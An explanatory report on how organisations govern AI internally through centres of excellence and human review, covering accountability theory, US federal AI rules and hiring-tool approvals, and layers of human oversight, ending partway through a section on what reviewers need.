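# AI centres of excellence and human review: what internal governance guarantees and what regulators still require

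## Internal governance, external regulation and what accountability means

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) need to decide which systems to allow, on what terms, and who checks the results. Much of this work happens through internal governance, meaning the bodies, rules and checks that a company, hospital or ministry sets up for itself. External regulation consists of legal duties that an outside authority or court enforces.

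Two internal arrangements for governing AI are especially common. In one, a central team, which many organisations call a centre of excellence, sets AI standards for everyone else. In the other, human review, a person checks what an AI system produces. Organisations offer both as assurance to boards, customers and regulators. The value of that assurance to outsiders depends on what the two arrangements consist of and on what it means to hold an organisation to account.

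### The centre of excellence

An AI centre of excellence (CoE) is a central team that sets an organisation's AI standards, advises its units and often approves their AI uses. Wright-Jones, in *Analytics Centre of Excellence*, traces the term "centre of excellence" to the early 2000s, when the research firm Gartner and others applied it to groups that managed one function, such as information management, across an organisation. Companies set up such groups when they installed large software systems for accounts and orders, and later when they installed the reporting tools known as business intelligence. TDWI's *Ten Mistakes to Avoid When Creating a Center of Excellence* (2006), written for business intelligence teams, described the centre as a team that promotes collaboration and best practice, and said it needs a clear charter and the authority to carry it out.

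The United States government followed the same path from general IT to AI. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, set up its centres in October 2017 to help them modernise their technology, according to its *IT Modernization Centers of Excellence*. Federal Times' *GSA Centers of Excellence initiative adding an AI focus* (2019) reported that AI would become the sixth area, after cloud adoption, contact centres, customer experience, data analytics and infrastructure. The centres lend expertise but do not license what other agencies do with AI, and the AI centre's stated task is to speed up adoption.

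AI centres still resemble the earlier centres of excellence they developed from. Microsoft's guidance for business customers describes an AI centre as an internal team of experts with an executive sponsor. The team defines and enforces standards, receives and ranks project requests, and reports results to leadership. The suggested performance measures include adoption rates and compliance levels, so one team is responsible for both how quickly AI spreads and how well the units follow the rules. Microsoft advises companies that already have a cloud computing centre to build AI into that team, and to turn the centre from a gatekeeper into an adviser as adoption matures. IDC's *Organizations Seek Competitive Edge with AI Centers of Excellence* (2025) likewise found many organisations creating AI centres on the traditional model.

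An outsider therefore can't tell much about the team's powers from its name. A centre of excellence may hold a veto, or it may run training courses. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes an example of the stronger kind at the payments company Mastercard, where a Governance Council must approve high-risk AI applications. The executive in charge of the company's AI centre of excellence chairs the council, and its members include the chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects go ahead without the council's review.

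### In, on and out of the loop

The vocabulary for human review draws heavily on the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether they use force only on a human command, under an operator who can override them, or with no human involvement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, still uses the same division. PDPC applies it to examples from ordinary business.

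A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve or can change an AI output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor may ask an AI system for possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor decides on the diagnosis and treatment. A human is *on the loop* when the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In PDPC's example, satellite navigation software plans the route, and the driver can change its settings on the way if the road is congested. The example is loose because the driver also picks among the routes at the start. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can override the system as it acts, as when an online shop's software recommends products to each visitor.

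PDPC suggests that an organisation choose among these levels of human involvement by estimating how probable and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be. A poor food recommendation does little damage because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can generate recommendations without human involvement. PDPC also lists other factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether a person could feasibly take part.

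*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, points out that many people who speak of a human "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. The definition matters because human involvement can differ between parts of the same system. Suade Labs, a company in PDPC's guide that sells software for financial regulatory reporting, keeps human experts in the loop for the system's results, because interpreting them takes knowledge of the law and mistakes are expensive. For tuning the underlying model, it keeps people only on the loop.

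AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps, make the forms of human oversight even harder to tell apart. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocommunications regulator, IMDA, sets out four levels of human involvement, from closest to loosest. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as deleting a database or paying out more than a set amount. At the fourth, a person observes and may audit the actions afterwards. An agent at the third level has a human in the loop for a large payment, but perhaps nobody watching the steps that led up to it.

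Human oversight is the wider term for monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity, often spread over several layers of people. "Deliberate" here means that an organisation must assign people to the task, train them and give them a place in its structure. An employee who happens to notice a strange output and mentions it to a colleague is being useful, but the organisation cannot count this as oversight.

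### Why organisations present the two together

An AI centre of excellence and a human reviewer make different decisions. If a bank wants a model to score loan applicants, the centre decides whether the lending department may use it, with which data and under what conditions. The reviewer decides whether a particular applicant's score is right. The centre does most of its work before launch, so it sees few individual scores. The reviewer sees many scores but has no say in whether the bank should be scoring people this way. The centre can make human review a condition of its approval, which makes the review look like the natural completion of the centre's work.

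The first area of PDPC's guide is internal governance structures and the second is the level of human involvement. The guide lists choosing that level among the jobs of the people who run internal governance. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group in 2019, also link governance to human involvement. They name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. Human-in-command means authority over whether and when to use a system at all.

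Another, simpler reason is that organisations already know how to run a committee and require a signature. PDPC presents it as an advantage that organisations can introduce ethical principles through familiar corporate structures. DiNapoli finds a similar appeal in the language of the loop, which is reassuring because it describes the relation between people and automated processes in simple terms.

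Survey evidence suggests that AI centres of excellence and human review are both widespread but uneven. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI* (March 2025) found that organisations often fully centralise AI risk and compliance, for instance in a centre of excellence, but more often divide technical staff and the adoption of AI tools between the centre and the units. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports from the same survey that 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees check everything it produces before use. A similar share said employees check a fifth of it or less, so two organisations could both tell customers that people review their AI output while reviewing very different amounts of it.

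### Accountability as a relation

Organisations commonly say that such controls make them "accountable". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower, testable definition. He defines accountability as a relation in which one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, an audit office or a court.

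Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, arguing that without it the actor is merely supplying information and can stop when it likes. Consequences can include a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, as well as fines. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still report to a parliament that can.

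The definition excludes much of what people call accountability. Transparency is a precondition, but publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. Control is broader than accountability, because a manager can direct conduct in advance through orders and budgets without anyone having to justify anything afterwards. Much of what centres of excellence and reviewers do is control in this sense, even when they do it very well.

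By this definition, the bank's lending department is accountable to the centre of excellence, because it must explain its model to the centre, which can question the explanation and refuse approval. The centre is in turn accountable to the executives who pay for it. It reports to them, and they can question its work, cut its budget or replace its head. But the centre is not accountable to the applicant whom the bank turned down. It owes that person no explanation, the applicant has no standing to question it, and it faces no consequences if the applicant thinks its work is poor.

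Bovens describes this pattern in public bodies, where the minister or director answers to the outside world and the lower ranks answer to their superiors, which he calls internal accountability. Those in the middle are a forum for the people below them and an actor towards the people above. The pattern is not a defect particular to AI centres, and outsiders can get round it by holding the organisation as a whole responsible. Courts often do this because it avoids what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people are involved in a decision, an outsider can rarely establish who contributed what. An AI decision may have passed through a software supplier, a central team, a business unit and a reviewer.

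Companies publish reports on their AI without being legally compelled to, and they also face newspaper investigations and the loss of customers. Bovens leaves room for counting this as accountability, since he accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations and treats bad publicity as a consequence. But he considers it an open empirical question whether voluntary account-giving to interest groups and clients amounts to full accountability, because those groups often lack the power to judge and sanction. He was also writing about public institutions, which in a democracy owe citizens an account through ministers and parliaments. Private companies do not answer to citizens in this way. A press campaign may force a company to explain one decision, but it does not entitle the next rejected applicant to an explanation. Any dependable right to one has to come from law or contract.

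Adding a human reviewer does not in itself create accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not guarantee better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe how this deflection can happen when a badly designed arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

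The EDPS cites Ofqual, the English exams regulator, as an example of oversight without authority. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Its members were outsiders who could give their opinion, which is more than most corporate AI committees offer, but the group still lacked one element of accountability, the ability to impose consequences.

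### Four questions to ask of a control

Bovens distinguishes whether a relation counts as accountability, which is a yes-or-no question, from how adequate that accountability is, which is a matter of degree. Claims about internal AI controls need a similar separation, because evidence for one claim often has to be used in place of evidence for another. Four questions distinguish these claims.

1. Does the control exist? A charter, a policy or a list of members can settle this.
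2. Is it carried out? This takes records of what the centre approved and refused, and of what reviewers looked at and changed.
3. Does it work? Only measurement can tell, for example of how many wrong outputs reviewers catch.
4. Can an outsider check it and act on the answer? The outsider needs access to the evidence and some power to impose consequences.

The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person takes an active part and is in a position to do so, from "effective" oversight, which has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Oversight can therefore be meaningful without being effective, for example when a reviewer works conscientiously through every file but misses most of the errors.

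Polls of companies mostly address the first two questions, and even then they reflect what respondents believe about their own employers. In *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, published in 2026 by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 26% said that humans review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said that humans step in only when alerted, and 20% did not know. Only 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. A survey covered in Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* found that 95% of organisations do not let agents take high-stakes decisions entirely by themselves, yet only one in five had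 tested a plan for responding to AI failures. The prohibition is easy to adopt, but most of these organisations have not tested whether it would hold or what would happen if it did not.

An organisation can do much to answer the first three questions for itself. IMDA, for instance, recommends that companies track how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, and that they regularly audit human oversight to check that it still works. Management may learn a great deal from these figures, but outsiders will see them only if the organisation shares them or somebody can compel it to.

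That compulsion comes from several kinds of outside rule. Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about people, and lets those people and a public authority help enforce it. Product safety law sets conditions for placing a product on the market, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, borrows much of its design from it. In some industries, especially banking, a permanent supervisor examines firms year after year. Legislators have also begun to write separate laws for the developers of the most capable AI models. Under liability law, a court decides after harm has occurred whether an organisation must pay for it. Voluntary frameworks do not replace any of these. PDPC tells organisations that adopting its own guide may help them demonstrate good practice but "will not absolve" them from complying with the law.

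## How an AI centre of excellence sets rules and approves uses

A centre of excellence has only the powers that its organisation gives it, and executives can create or close one with a memo. Its founding documents set out those powers, but most organisations do not publish these documents.

### Charter, sponsor, members, money and decision rights

The charter sets up the centre and states its purpose, which systems it covers and what it may decide. A charter that covers only "AI projects" can miss a payroll package that happens to contain AI. An executive sponsor secures the centre's funding and backs it when a business unit objects.

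The consultancy BCG advises companies to set up such teams, which it calls AI hubs, but sees no single right place for them in the hierarchy. A hub under the head of technology is tied to the company's systems, while one under the finance chief is tied to spending. BCG says a hub can have anywhere from 10 full-time employees to 100 or more.

A centre's membership affects what it notices and how quickly it moves. In The People Space's *AI centres of excellence are taking shape. Is HR in the room?*, Gartner analyst Emily Rose McRae describes groups dominated by IT staff or AI enthusiasts that prescribe more training when employees ignore a tool, though the employees may be overloaded or unconvinced. Groups led by lawyers or compliance staff tend to move more slowly.

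*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires each of the largest US federal agencies to convene an AI governance board. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs the board, and its members must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights, among others.

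A centre with its own budget can hire testers and wait for their results. If it depends on the business units for fees or borrowed staff, it has to stay on good terms with the people whose projects it judges.

Decision rights specify who can make each kind of decision. An outsider interested in risk should check whether the centre can refuse a use, whether it can stop a system already running, and who can overrule it. If a sales director can overrule the centre without giving a written reason, its refusals are only advisory.

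### Who builds, who approves and who answers

Organisations divide this work between the centre and the business units in three common ways.

| Form | Who builds | Who approves | Who answers to management for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The central team | The central team | Mainly the central team |
| Federated | Each unit | Each unit, under common standards | The unit |
| Hub-and-spoke | The centre, the units or both | The centre for the platform and for risk; the units for priorities | The unit for business results, the centre for the platform and the rules |

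Centralising keeps scarce experts together and lets one team see every system, but requests have to wait for that team. Federated units work faster and know their own business, but each has to apply the common standards to itself. BCG expects many companies to start with a strong hub and pass ownership to the units as they gain experience. One of its unnamed examples, a medical technology maker, began with about 15 people in the hub. Another, a large technology company, has about 100 people working on AI, mostly in the units.

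The software company GitLab describes its version of hub-and-spoke in its public handbook. According to GitLab's *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, a central team called Enterprise AI runs the shared platform and sets the standards. Each business function, such as sales or finance, has an AI Transformation Owner, a senior person who decides which problems to tackle first. Below the owners are "Champions", ordinary employees who spend 5 to 10% of their time suggesting and testing uses. Computer Weekly reports that GitLab has applied the model to its internal employee support.

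Under GitLab's table of decision rights, the owner sets priorities within a function, and larger requests go to that function's executive sponsor. Enterprise AI decides how to build a solution and which platforms and tools to use. It also reviews security, data and governance, with published response times. When employees build something themselves, the owner checks it against the company's strategy and standards.

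So the team that reviews the risks also builds many of the systems it reviews. The table has no entry for refusing a use or switching off a running one, although GitLab's *Operating Rhythm* assigns emergencies to an on-call member of the central team. In the handbook's worked example, a Champion notices colleagues spending six hours a week reformatting customer emails. The owner and an engineer build an AI tool for the job, the Champion tries it out, and it reaches the whole function after two rounds of changes in a week. The example includes quality testing but no separate risk review, which may be proportionate for reformatting emails but would not be for ranking job applicants.

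### One request: a tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a company's recruiting department wants to buy software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Few companies publish their approval process in detail, but many draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify compliance with it. It has four functions: *govern* (policies and responsibilities), *map* (the purpose of a system and the people it could affect), *measure* (testing) and *manage* (deciding what to do about the risks). Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, so a company can follow the framework carefully and still approve a poor tool. US government rules are more specific about what must be done and recorded.

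The process starts with an intake form, on which the recruiters name the vendor, describe the data the tool will use and explain what they will do with the ranking. The last answer matters most because reading the top 50 applications first is a different use from rejecting everyone below 50th place, even though the software is the same. The form records the tool's purpose, the date and who in the department is responsible for it.

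The centre then enters the tool in its AI inventory, a list of the organisation's AI uses. Each entry needs a permanent ID, because vendors rename products and departments reword their descriptions. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* includes a complaint that some agencies do not maintain these IDs in the US government's inventory, which makes it hard to follow a system from one year to the next. The entry should also show whether the tool is planned, on trial, in operation or retired.

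The next step is to assign a risk tier, which determines how much checking follows. OMB's main dividing line is whether an AI use is "high-impact", meaning that its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, a person's safety or access to employment. In the memorandum, OMB presumes that tools for screening and hiring federal employees are high-impact. An agency may conclude otherwise, but an official must put the reasons in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer.

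In August 2026 the director of OPM, the government's personnel office, explained how to apply this line to tools like the one in the example. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, concludes that a ranking tool is typically not high-impact if an official reviews the whole application, justifies the decision from that record and can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If the official merely ratifies the ranking, or nobody can trace how the tool produced a score, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact even though a person signs off the result. A vendor that keeps its scoring method secret will therefore have trouble getting its product into the lower tier. An auditor should ask for the written determination first, because a tool in the lower tier is exempt from most of the later checks.

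If the tool stays in the high tier, specialists examine it. Lawyers look at discrimination and data protection law, which later sections cover. Security staff check where the vendor stores the CVs and who can access them. Data staff ask whether the applicants in the tool's training data resemble the company's own. For contracts, OMB recommends terms that stop a vendor from training its commercial products on an agency's data without express permission.

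Buyers rarely see a vendor's code. When agencies can't see it, OMB requires them to test the system from the outside, for instance by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. A company could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or in a gap for parental leave, and compare the rankings. Designing such a test and interpreting the result requires expertise. ExecutiveGov reports that officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they had limited access to technical experts who could evaluate vendors' proposals and AI performance.

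The results go into an impact assessment. Under M-25-21, it covers the expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, cost and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps. The agency keeps the reviewer's comments on file and sends them to the person who must sign to accept the risk. Banks' three lines of defence use a stronger form of this separation.

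The centre can refuse, approve or approve with conditions. For the CV tool, it might require recruiters to open every application before rejecting anyone, forbid automatic rejections and limit the approval to a year. The signed decision should list these conditions in terms that someone can later check, rather than vague ones such as "use responsibly".

Monitoring shows whether the conditions hold. Kupor recommends sampling the tool's output, especially decisions that would rule out an applicant. For example, a recruiter might read a random set of low-ranked CVs each month without seeing the scores. The logs, samples and applicants' complaints form the record at this stage.

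The centre should review the tool again after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update to the system, or to the way people use it, that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A new underlying model would count if it ranked people differently. Using the tool for promotions would also count, even if the vendor had changed nothing. Kupor adds a third reason to reopen the decision, evidence that the human review is not working as the agency described. The centre then updates the assessment and obtains a new signature, or withdraws the tool and marks it retired in the inventory.

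### The United States federal version

The US government once had an AI Center of Excellence, which the *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) created within the General Services Administration (GSA). The centre had to bring people together, publish information about AI projects, advise agencies and help them apply federal data policies. Like GSA's other centres, it could not approve or refuse another agency's system. Congress told GSA to staff it as far as practicable with existing employees and people on loan.

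The section of the law that created the centre was due to expire in December 2025, five years after enactment. In July 2025, GAO still counted the centre among the government-wide AI requirements. By October 2026, GSA's *SI governance* listed a chief officer, a decision-making board and an oversight committee that handles intake of new uses, but no AI centre of excellence. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*, the president ordered agencies in September 2026 to use that term instead of "AI", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. GSA's wider programme of centres for modernising government technology is based on a separate law. Nextgov's *New law enshrines modernization Centers of Excellence effort* (2020) reported that this law would lapse seven years after enactment.

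Each agency has the power to approve its own AI. OMB memorandum M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept much of its structure. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, at least 57 agencies had already appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. Under the new memorandum, every agency had 60 days to name one, and the largest had 90 days to convene a board. By April 2026, all agencies except the intelligence services had to apply minimum practices to their high-impact AI. Under Kupor's guidance of August 2026, the memorandum is still the governing rule.

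The practices begin with the testing and impact assessment described above. After launch, agencies must monitor performance, train operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision must, where appropriate, have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and users and the public must be able to give feedback. An agency that cannot meet the practices must stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them and tracks the certification centrally. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

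GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses in the government-wide inventory for 2025, more than double the 1,757 it gave for 2024. FedScoop put the increase at nearly 70%, evidently because it used a different total for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, up from 21 in 2023. The 2025 inventory does not include the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

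The reported totals don't reliably show how much AI use has grown. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. It had started to include research and development projects in its count.

Agencies' risk classifications are hard to interpret. About 12% of the uses in the 2025 inventory are labelled high-impact. A year earlier, about 16% carried the older labels for uses that affected rights or safety, but the criteria changed in between. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they decided were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume they are. Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies revised their inventories, in some cases adding detail and in others removing the high-impact label.

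Removing a label may correct an honest mistake, but it also means that the minimum practices no longer apply, and the agency making the decision is the one that would otherwise have to do the extra work. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that many agencies justified their decisions by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for an action, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all, because that is much easier to establish. Her test would bring many more systems under the rules, including some that matter little.

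Under OMB's text, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and Kupor agrees that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. But under Kupor's guidance, a recruiter's *independent* review can take a CV-ranking tool out of the high-impact tier. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend some of them, greatly influencing who gets hired, and still escape the minimum practices. The defence of the guidance is that an official who actually reviews each application makes the decision, and that agencies had been too cautious about useful software. That defence depends on how officials behave once they have the tool, but the agency chooses the risk tier beforehand, from a description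 of how they are supposed to behave.

### How approvals fail

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and other services, had an AI governance structure that existed largely on paper. GAO found that the agency published none of the required AI inventories from 2021 through 2024, MeriTalk reports, and the first appeared in March 2026. In September 2026 SBA's inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of the agency's managers, found that SBA had never convened its AI governance board, more than a year after OMB's deadline. The agency also had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

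The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, and the inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. The public would probably not have learned that the board had never met without an outside requirement to have a board and a watchdog entitled to ask about it.

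A board that meets can still lack power. In March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology, and dissolved it little more than a week later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank. The council could have advised Google on a product but could not have stopped one, and Google could end it at will. The dispute over its membership drew more attention than its lack of authority, which different members would not have changed.

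For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launching products, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics that determined rewards. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Employees who raised concerns therefore took a personal risk. Interviews cannot establish how common these conditions are, but the study explains how a company can have an ethics policy and sincere people working on it and still release the same products it would have released without them.

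Many AI centres also have two conflicting jobs, promoting AI use and governing it. BCG wants its hubs to provide strategic coherence, speed, governance and adoption, and only governance gives a hub a reason to refuse a use. GitLab's quarterly review covers the number of uses shipped, how widely people adopted them and the value they delivered. Its published agenda has no item for refusals or incidents. Participants can still raise them, but a team will pay more attention to the numbers it reports every quarter.

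The federal government has also openly given the same officials the jobs of promoting and overseeing AI. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet on M-25-21 that describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". These officers also decide on waivers and oversee risk classification. OPM has a similar dual role in hiring. It explains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that it issued its guidance to speed up the use of AI, and it is adding AI features to the hiring software it provides to other agencies.

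There is a reasonable case for having one team both help with AI projects and approve them. The team hears about projects early because it helps build them, and people have less reason to avoid it than if it only refused requests. McRae has seen centres get "bogged down in permission and policy". Separate teams also bring delays and duplicated work. A workable compromise is for the centre to help with projects while someone whose bonus does not depend on adoption gives final approval for high-risk uses.

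Even a strict centre can only review the AI uses it knows about. Employees can open a free chatbot account in a browser, and a department can buy a small subscription on a company credit card. This is usually called shadow AI, and GAO (2026) lists it among the risks in its own AI strategy, alongside inaccurate results and data breaches. Purchasing records and network traffic reveal some of it, but an employee who summarises a CV on a personal phone will probably leave no trace in either.

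Other tools get past intake because nobody thinks of them as new. Suppose a company bought its applicant database years ago to store CVs, and the vendor now adds a button that ranks them. Recruiters get the new feature without anyone signing a contract or filing a request. On paper, OMB's definition of a significant modification would probably cover this if the centre had approved an earlier AI feature in the same product. But OMB's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form instead of use by use. This avoids thousands of trivial entries but gives less detail about what people do with the products. A contract clause can help a private company by requiring the vendor to give notice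 of new AI features and deliver them switched off.

An approval condition can also fail to change what the software allows. The centre may require recruiters to open every application, while the software still lets them select 300 low-ranked applicants and reject them with one click. The company could have the vendor disable bulk rejection, hide the score until a recruiter has opened the CV, or make the licence expire with the approval. When the software enforces a condition, the centre doesn't have to rely on people remembering it. GitLab's shared platform makes this kind of control easier, because employees get the email tool through a central plugin that the company can update for everyone at once and could presumably withdraw the same way. It could do neither if 200 employees each used their own private prompt.

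Software can confirm that a recruiter opened a CV, and perhaps how long it was open, but not whether the recruiter formed an independent view of the applicant.

### Evidence on outcomes

Very little evidence shows that a centre of excellence improves AI decisions. Most of the available figures come from firms that sell advice or software for setting one up, and those figures mainly concern speed and money.

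BCG reports that the medical technology company in its example cut the time needed to bring new uses to market by 50%, but it doesn't name the company or compare it with similar companies that had no hub. BCG also attributes 70% of the value from AI to changes in how companies organise and carry out work, based on its own experience. It reports that "future-built" companies had 1.7 times the revenue growth of laggards, but it doesn't separate companies with a hub from those without one. Successful companies may also have more money to spend on AI.

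McKinsey's 2025 survey, as The People Space summarises it, found that oversight of AI governance by the chief executive was among the factors most strongly correlated with a higher reported effect on profits. This suggests that senior attention may matter, but respondents were judging their own companies and the correlation could run either way. The finding also doesn't isolate the effect of a centre. Of the 25 organisational attributes that McKinsey tested, redesigning the way people work had the largest effect on whether companies saw profits from generative AI, and a company can do that without a centre.

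None of these figures measures the harm that a centre prevented, such as a bad ranking tool rejecting qualified applicants. The federal inventories and audits come from more independent sources and are better evidence that a control exists or that somebody carries it out, but they provide little evidence of whether it works. For example, SBA could convene its board and complete its inventory next month without changing which loans its fraud model flags.

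A company could learn more from its own records by counting how many requests its centre refused or changed, how many running tools had never gone through intake, and how often approved and unapproved tools caused incidents. The last comparison could mislead, because a good centre spends most of its time on the riskiest tools, which may cause more incidents even after a thorough review. Introducing the approval process in some departments before others would give a fairer test. GitLab's published account of its model contains none of these figures.

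## How human review works and how many cases it can cover

When a centre of excellence makes human review a condition of approval, someone still has to decide at what stage a person checks the system's work and how many cases that person can review in a day. These decisions limit how many errors even a conscientious reviewer can catch.

### Four places for a reviewer

An organisation can put a human in the loop for every output. The reviewer sees the output, ideally next to the material the AI worked from, and can accept, change or reject it. A recruiter who sees a score without the CV cannot tell whether the score is wrong. Reviewers working this way miss plausible errors, and they miss patterns because they judge one case at a time. For example, a tool may rank applicants with career gaps slightly too low on average even though each ranking looks defensible.

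When software flags only some cases for review, such as those where the AI's confidence is low or a large sum is at stake, the reviewer has more time to check and correct each one. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whom the AI has obviously evaluated fairly, leaving far fewer for a person to check. The reviewer doesn't see errors in the cases that aren't flagged, including errors the AI makes confidently.

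*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in the US food assistance programme. It assumes that AI can detect some types of payment error and not others. Even when the AI found every error of the detectable types, only 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. That number rose to 27 when staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases.

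A third option is to sample outputs after they have taken effect. The reviewer can correct the sampled cases if the harm is reversible, and can report recurring faults to whoever maintains the system. Reviewers miss most errors because they fall outside the sample. But a random sample, unlike a set of flagged cases, shows how often the AI is wrong across all its work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for companies that use AI in their own research, recommends recording the defects in random subsets of AI output, their severity, and whether anyone found them during review, after it, or only once the output was in use.

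In live monitoring, the human on the loop watches a dashboard or a stream of alerts and can pause the system or take over. Errors that happen fast or look like normal activity get past this person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the person monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Taking over also takes time, and stopping the system can't recall a payment that has already left the bank. For AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

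### Layers of oversight in a hospital

Organisations often combine these arrangements. Gaube and colleagues' framework can describe such combinations by separating a *task layer*, where people and AI do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it.

The main example is a tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The task layer consists of the tool, the radiologists or emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT systems. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. Software records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes for them.

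The framework divides oversight further into at least three layers, which differ in what people look at and what they can change.

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. A designer notices that accuracy has drifted and retrains the model.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

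A radiologist who sees the tool miss the same kind of small bleed five times can correct those reports but can't retrain the model. Someone with the power to act has to receive the complaint. In the CT example, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses. A centre of excellence that monitors approved systems works mainly in these slower layers and depends on front-line reviewers for much of its information.

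The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who uses the tool to diagnose is also its real-time overseer. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other, a problem that an organisation chart naming both might not show.

### What the reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight of an AI system as oversight that reduces its risks, and they set out four conditions that a person must meet to provide it.

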